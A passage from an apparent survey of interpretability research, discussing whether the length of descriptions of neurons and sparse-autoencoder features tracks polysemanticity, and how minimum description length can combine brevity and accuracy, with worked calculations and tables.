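The only polysemantic feature in the table has fewer components than two of the others. Alternation is the most natural way to write down several meanings, so its frequency should indicate polysemanticity better than the total number of components does. Boggust and colleagues chart alternation and sequence separately, find that both increase with depth, and treat both as signs of complexity.

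An increase in alternation would be only weak evidence of polysemanticity anyway, because the alternatives may be closely related, like "left" and "right".

The prompt also makes alternation less likely for polysemantic features. It instructs GPT-4o-mini to look for patterns that occur across all ten excerpts, and none of the four worked examples contains an alternation. If eight excerpts are about dogs and two about invoices, the model may well write `[:field dog:]`. If invoices activate the feature less strongly than dogs do, the ten excerpts may not include any invoices.

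It is also unclear whether the descriptions are equally accurate in every layer. The published averages combine all layers, so descriptions of late features could be both longer and worse. When GPT-4o-mini can't find a simple pattern, it might add components that happen to fit the ten excerpts. To rule this out, one could compare only features with similar detection and purity scores. The data probably exist already, since the viewer from Boggust and colleagues lists almost 26,000 scored semantic regexes for each Gemma set, or about 1,000 for each of the model's 26 layers.

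### Can complexity rise while polysemanticity stays flat?

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* also compares layers, but it measures how similar five descriptions of the same feature are. It covers one early, one middle and one late layer in each of four models, including sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2. The lack of a consistent trend in this similarity with depth wouldn't contradict the rise in components.

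Suppose an early-layer feature responds to forms of "run" and a late-layer one responds to birth details in biographies. The first might need a semantic regex with one component, and the second a regex with three. PRISM's five descriptions of each feature could still be nearly identical to one another (five versions of "run" for the first, five of "place and date of birth" for the second), so their average similarity would be high for both features. Adding a condition to a single meaning lengthens the semantic regex without making the feature polysemantic.

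PRISM also draws on many long excerpts with high average activations, while the semantic regexes use ten short ones with the highest peak activations. PRISM covers only three layers per model, so it could miss a gradual trend. Its descriptions of Gemma features also fit poorly, so a flat result for Gemma wouldn't be strong evidence that polysemanticity is constant.

### A test where the complexity is known

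Nobody knows the true complexity of a language-model feature, so it is hard to check whether description length tracks it. *Evolving Explanations* (Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler, 2026) studies a case where the thing to describe is a formula, whose size is easy to count. It uses symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a dataset. A formula's size is the number of variables, constants and operations in it, which are called nodes. For example, $x_1 \cdot x_2$ has three nodes.

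A language model, Llama 3 8B, described each formula in words. It began with the overall trend (level 0) and added detail one level at a time:

- Level 1: each term and the direction of its effect.
- Level 2: how large the effects are relative to each other.
- Level 3: nonlinear effects and interactions.
- Level 4: a full account of every term.

At each level, a second copy of the model tried to reconstruct the formula from the description alone. The description passed if the results of the original and reconstructed formulas never differed by more than 2% of the outcome's standard deviation across 200 inputs. Otherwise the first model moved up a level. Mayrhuber and colleagues fitted ten formulas to each of five datasets and ran the procedure five times per formula, for 250 runs in total.

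| Dataset | Nodes | Runs that passed | Median level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman #2 | 3 | 100% | 1 |
| Synthetic polynomial | 7 | 88% | 2 |
| Synthetic trigonometric | 5–17 | 90% | 1 |
| Diabetes | 9–13 | 80% | 1 |
| Friedman #1 | 12–17 | 62% | 2 |

Overall, 84% of runs passed, and 63% of these needed exactly level 1. The correlation between a formula's size and the level it needed was only 0.28, so size accounts for about 8% of the variance in level. The correlation was higher within the Friedman #1 dataset (0.43) and the trigonometric dataset (0.35).

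The relationship is weak partly because a larger formula isn't necessarily a more difficult one. The diabetes formulas are larger than the polynomial one but typically needed less detail. They are linear, so each variable has a separate effect, whereas the polynomial multiplies variables together.

The same formula also often needed different levels of detail in different runs. In four of the five datasets, this variation was larger than the variation between formulas. This was inevitable in two of the four, because all ten fits gave the same formula. The other two, diabetes and Friedman #1, are better evidence that a description's level of detail depends heavily on chance.

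The true correlation may be stronger than 0.28. Runs that failed at every level have no minimum level, and they were most common for Friedman #1, which has some of the largest formulas. No formula had more than 17 nodes, and a narrow range of sizes tends to lower a correlation.

The levels are also a rough measure of detail, and Mayrhuber and colleagues don't report how many words the descriptions contained. A list of terms and directions shouldn't be enough to recover the coefficients of a diabetes formula to within 2%, yet most of the diabetes runs passed, typically at level 1. The model presumably included the coefficients without being asked. If so, the level reflects what the prompt asked for more than what the description contained.

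The study does have one advantage over the comparison of layers, because it requires every description to reach the same accuracy before its level counts. It also shows the value of generating a description more than once. GPT-4o-mini wrote the semantic regexes with a setting that makes its output vary, so another run might give the same feature a different number of components. This random variation makes length an unreliable guide to a single feature, but it mostly averages out over 1,000 features per layer. Averaging would not remove a consistent bias, such as a tendency to add components whenever a feature is hard to describe.

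## Can brevity and accuracy be combined in one measure?

Fidelity scores don't penalise length, so a method needs some other way to keep descriptions short. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* uses a tolerance of 0.02, but nothing about neurons makes 0.02 the right improvement to require from each added concept. Minimum description length (MDL), an idea from statistics, measures length and accuracy in the same unit, bits, so the two can be added.

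Suppose someone wants to send a neuron's activations to a colleague who already has the images and knows which concepts are in each one. They could send every activation, or they could send a description, from which the colleague predicts the activations, followed by a list of corrections. A more accurate description leaves smaller corrections, which take fewer bits to write down. MDL chooses the description that minimizes the total length of the description and its corrections. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) writes this total as $|H| + |D:H|$, the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data given the hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is the description and the data are the activations.

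### When is another concept worth its bits?

This example assumes that the prediction errors are Gaussian (they follow a bell curve). A neuron's description has a correlation of 0.37, close to the average for ResNet-50, and adding one more concept would raise the correlation to 0.39.

Naming one concept out of 8,438, about the size of Oikarinen and Weng's concept set, takes $\log_2 8{,}438 \approx 13$ bits. The concept also needs a weight. The error in a weight estimated from $n$ images shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the number of distinguishable values grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. Specifying one of them takes about $\log_2 \sqrt{n} = \frac{1}{2} \log_2 n$ bits.

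On the other side are the corrections. Recording a Gaussian error takes $\log_2 \sigma$ bits plus a constant, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. At a correlation of $r$, the variance of the errors is $1 - r^2$ times the variance of the activations. The constants cancel, and the new concept saves

$$\frac{n}{2}\log_2\frac{1-0.37^2}{1-0.39^2} \approx 0.0128\,n \text{ bits.}$$

| Bits | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
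|---|---|---|
| Naming the concept | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Stating its weight | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Saved on corrections | 12.8 | 128.2 |
| Net saving | −5.2 | 108.5 |

So the concept is worth adding with 10,000 images but not with 1,000. The two sides balance at around 1,400 images. The answer depends on the number of images, even for the same neuron, because a gain of 0.02 measured on 1,000 images could easily be chance.

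### How this differs from a fixed tolerance

A tolerance of 0.02 asks for the same gain in correlation every time. Under MDL, with the same assumptions as above, the smallest gain that justifies another concept depends on the correlation so far:

| Correlation so far | Gain needed, 1,000 images | Gain needed, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.157 | 0.052 |
| 0.10 | 0.086 | 0.013 |
| 0.37 | 0.028 | 0.003 |
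| 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

The test for the first concept is much stricter than before. With 10,000 images, the correlation between a neuron and an unrelated concept has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so a correlation of 0.052 is more than five standard deviations from zero. A one-concept description is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, and a neuron that no concept fits gets a description of length zero. The test for later concepts is much easier, so for well-described neurons MDL would keep minor meanings that the tolerance leaves out.

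The difference is clearest for the invented neuron that responds equally strongly to ten unrelated concepts. $R$ is the correlation that all ten reach together, and the other columns give the number of concepts in the description:

| $R$ | Tolerance of 0.02 | MDL, 10,000 images | MDL, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

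In this example, MDL finds all ten meanings or none. That is a real improvement, because the tolerance makes the neuron look monosemantic when $R$ is 0.1, while MDL gives it no description at all. (Real neurons respond to some concepts more strongly than others, so they would often get a length in between.)

But which of the two lengths the neuron gets still depends on the size of the dataset. A very large dataset creates the opposite problem. With a million images, a concept only has to explain about 0.003% of the variance to be included, so the description of a neuron that responds to birds could fill up with species that activate it slightly more or less than average. MDL finds the shortest way to write down these particular activations, and the number of concepts this takes may differ from the number of meanings the neuron has.

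The contents of the concept set also matter, more than its size does. With 10,000 images, size makes little difference because naming a concept from a set of a million takes only about 7 bits more. The contents mattered when Oikarinen and Weng switched from labels to SigLIP. For a neuron that responds equally to ten species of bird, the MDL description would be "bird" (about 20 bits) rather than the list of species (about 197 bits), but only if the set includes "bird".

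The Gaussian assumption is also doubtful. Many neurons are nearly silent on most images and strongly active on a few, so their errors won't follow a bell curve. A code designed for errors like these would give a different stopping point.

### Choosing a sparse autoencoder by its description length

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) apply MDL to sparse autoencoders. They measure the description length of one activation vector, meaning all the activations in a layer at one token, rather than that of a single neuron or feature. The sender transmits which features are active and how strongly, and the receiver rebuilds the vector with the autoencoder's decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues set a limit on the error and look for the autoencoder that stays within it using the fewest bits, rather than adding the errors to the total.

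If $L_0$ features are active out of $D$, and each activation takes $B$ bits, the length is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

A published autoencoder for GPT-2 has about 65 of its 25,000 features active on each token. Sending them takes 1,405 bits per token, at 7 bits per activation plus the bits needed to identify which features are active. Sending GPT-2's own 768 activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

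The other extreme is to give every possible text of 128 tokens its own feature, so that only one is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues put this at 13,993 bits. The figure looks like a slip, because their formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006, and 13,993 is 7 *times* 1,999. The autoencoder would still need the fewest bits, but by a much smaller margin, and it captures only 93% of the variance while the other two codes are exact. A better argument against the extreme code is that the receiver would need an impossibly large decoder. The formula leaves out the decoder, on the grounds that it is sent only once. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) describes a training objective with a penalty for every feature in use, as well as for the activations and the errors.

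Ayonrinde and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders of different sizes on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and comparing those with the same reconstruction error. The largest had very few active features per image, and these looked like whole memorised digits. The smallest had many active features, which looked like dots and fragments. The shortest descriptions came from an autoencoder in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. Strokes seem the most sensible parts to divide a digit into. But the test used one small dataset, and the researchers judged whether the features were interpretable by looking at them.

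### Fewer active features can take more bits

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders to keep the number of active features low. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this isn't always the same as keeping the description short. Suppose that two properties, A and B, are each present in 10% of inputs. An autoencoder can have one feature for each, or it can split them into three features: "A only", "B only" and "both". These are the averages per input:

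| | Active features | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A and B independent, two features | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| A and B independent, three features | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| A and B nearly always together, two features | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| A and B nearly always together, three features | 0.11 | 0.598 |

"Nearly always together" means both are present in 9% of inputs. Splitting always lowers the number of active features, but it saves bits only if A and B often occur together. Choosing by bits instead of by the number of active features would therefore avoid some pointless splitting.

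The opposite can happen with broad and narrow concepts. If 20% of inputs show an animal and half of those animals are birds, separate features for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.938 bits. A code that first sends whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird takes 0.922 bits. This code has more active features on average (0.3 instead of 0.2), so choosing the code with the fewest active features would rule it out.

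These results depend on the table's assumption that the sender encodes every feature separately. If the sender encoded A and B as a pair, the two-feature version would take only 0.595 bits when A and B nearly always occur together, and splitting would save nothing. Ayonrinde and colleagues encode features separately because they think a person should be able to understand each feature alone and then combine the explanations, a requirement they call independent additivity. With thousands of features, nobody could learn what every combination means. They do allow tree-shaped codes like the animal one, since a person can understand each tree separately.

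*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) tests small blocks of directions instead of single directions. Blocks of two to four dimensions described the activations of DINOv3, an image model, in fewer bits than an ordinary sparse autoencoder did at the same error. The best unit for compression may therefore be larger than one feature.

### The shortest code can be polysemantic

A more serious problem is that compression can favor a merged feature over monosemantic ones. Suppose that 8% of images show a dog with a leash, 1% a dog alone and 1% a leash alone, that only one feature may be active at a time, and that each object the code misses or wrongly adds counts as an error of 1. With separate features for dogs and leashes, the code misses one object in 8% of images, so the average error is 0.08. With one merged "dog and leash" feature, it makes an error only in the 2% of images where one appears without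 the other, so the average error is 0.02.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study this effect in general. They prove that requiring features to be more monosemantic can never reduce the number of active features needed for a given error. In their simplified model, the requirement increases this number whenever the best autoencoder is polysemantic. The increase depends on how often concepts occur together, and it is zero if the best autoencoder is already monosemantic. They measure length by the average number of active features, not in bits, and their model assumes that the true concepts are known and at right angles to each other, which may not hold for real activations.

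Mencattini and colleagues also used the theory to check existing interpretability scores on autoencoders for Gemma. If one autoencoder has no more active features than another and no more error, the theory predicts that it will be at least as polysemantic. AutoInterp, a score that uses a language model as judge, put 89% of such pairs in the opposite order. They take this as a sign that the score doesn't track polysemanticity. However, their theorem is about the best possible autoencoder within each limit. A badly trained autoencoder can have more active features, more error and more polysemanticity than another, so an accurate score could also disagree with the prediction.

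### Conciseness as one virtue among several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, treat brevity as one of a dozen or so qualities that make an explanation good. Their framework isn't tied to one object. It can apply to the description of a neuron, an activation vector or a whole model. They distinguish three kinds of simplicity:

- Parsimony: the number of things the explanation mentions.
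- Conciseness: its length in bits, given what the listener already knows.
- Complexity: the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it.

The average lengths published for linear explanations measure parsimony. Ayonrinde and Jaburi object that parsimony counts a very complicated thing and a very simple one as one each. They say that switching from parsimony to conciseness solved three problems for sparse autoencoders, including unwanted feature splitting. Their reading of the 2024 paper is generous, because its argument about splitting rests on the small example with A and B.

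Another of their virtues is that an explanation should be hard to vary: no small change should improve

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid \text{explanation}) - \text{complexity}.$$

With both terms in bits, this is the MDL total with the sign reversed. A linear explanation could fail the test because the greedy search never removes or replaces a concept it has chosen, even if a later one makes it unnecessary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give great weight to fruitfulness, or success on new data. They call how to measure simplicity an open question.

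### Describing a whole model

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies description length to an entire model. Its compositional description length is the total length needed to describe the wiring between the model's parts, the contents of each part, and the translation of the parts into human terms. As in the work on sparse autoencoders, accuracy is a condition to meet, not a term in the sum. Gauderis and colleagues argue that this suits interpretability because researchers have the complete model, whereas a statistician has only noisy data about the world.

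Their example is a small classifier that takes 64 inputs and identifies an animal and its colour. Each parameter costs 8 bits, and each box or wire in the diagram costs 16:

| Version of the classifier | Wiring | Parameters | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large box | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Separate animal and colour parts that share a hidden step | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
| Colour part no longer uses the hidden step | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

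The last version is the shortest and the easiest to understand, since one can study colour without knowing how the model recognises animals. But if each box or wire added more than about 75 bits, the version with a single large box would be the shortest. Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact constants matter less than the direction of the change. The example also leaves out the number of bits needed to translate the parts into human terms, which is the hardest quantity to measure.

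It isn't obvious what to compress, even for a whole model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) looks for short descriptions of the parameters that matter on each input. The paper calls this "merely a proxy" for its real aim, a short description of the computation.

### Are bits a measure of reading effort?

The code from the first example uses 13 bits for every concept name, so "leporid" takes as many bits as "rabbit", although most readers would have to look up "leporid". Gauderis and colleagues accept that a concise description may not be easy to interpret, and that how easy it is depends on the reader's goals and knowledge.

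One objection is that a shorter description can be harder to interpret. The main reply is that one can choose the code to suit the reader. If easier descriptions always get shorter codes, shortening a description can't make it harder to interpret. For instance, "rabbit" could get 8 bits and "leporid" 20. This works, but someone first has to learn which descriptions people find easy, and that takes the kind of human study that a formula in bits was supposed to replace.

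Gauderis and colleagues also appeal to explanatory optimism, the conjecture that most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system is understandable to humans. If so, compression that keeps the important behaviour should tend to uncover understandable parts. Their proofs don't require the conjecture, and a reader who doubts it can still use the code, which will be longer than necessary if the conjecture is false. The calculation of length is valid either way, but a person may not understand the result. Ordinary description length also assumes a reader who can decode anything, so for future work they point to epiplexity, which measures information for an observer with limited computing power.

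Ayonrinde and Jaburi build the dependence on the chosen code into their definition by measuring length relative to background knowledge. "Lemur" is a short description only for someone who knows what a lemur is. Length can therefore reasonably vary between readers, but a figure in bits needs to be reported with its code, much as an average number of concepts needs to be reported with its tolerance. Researchers could also repeat the calculation with a second reasonable code and check whether the same neurons still have the longest descriptions.
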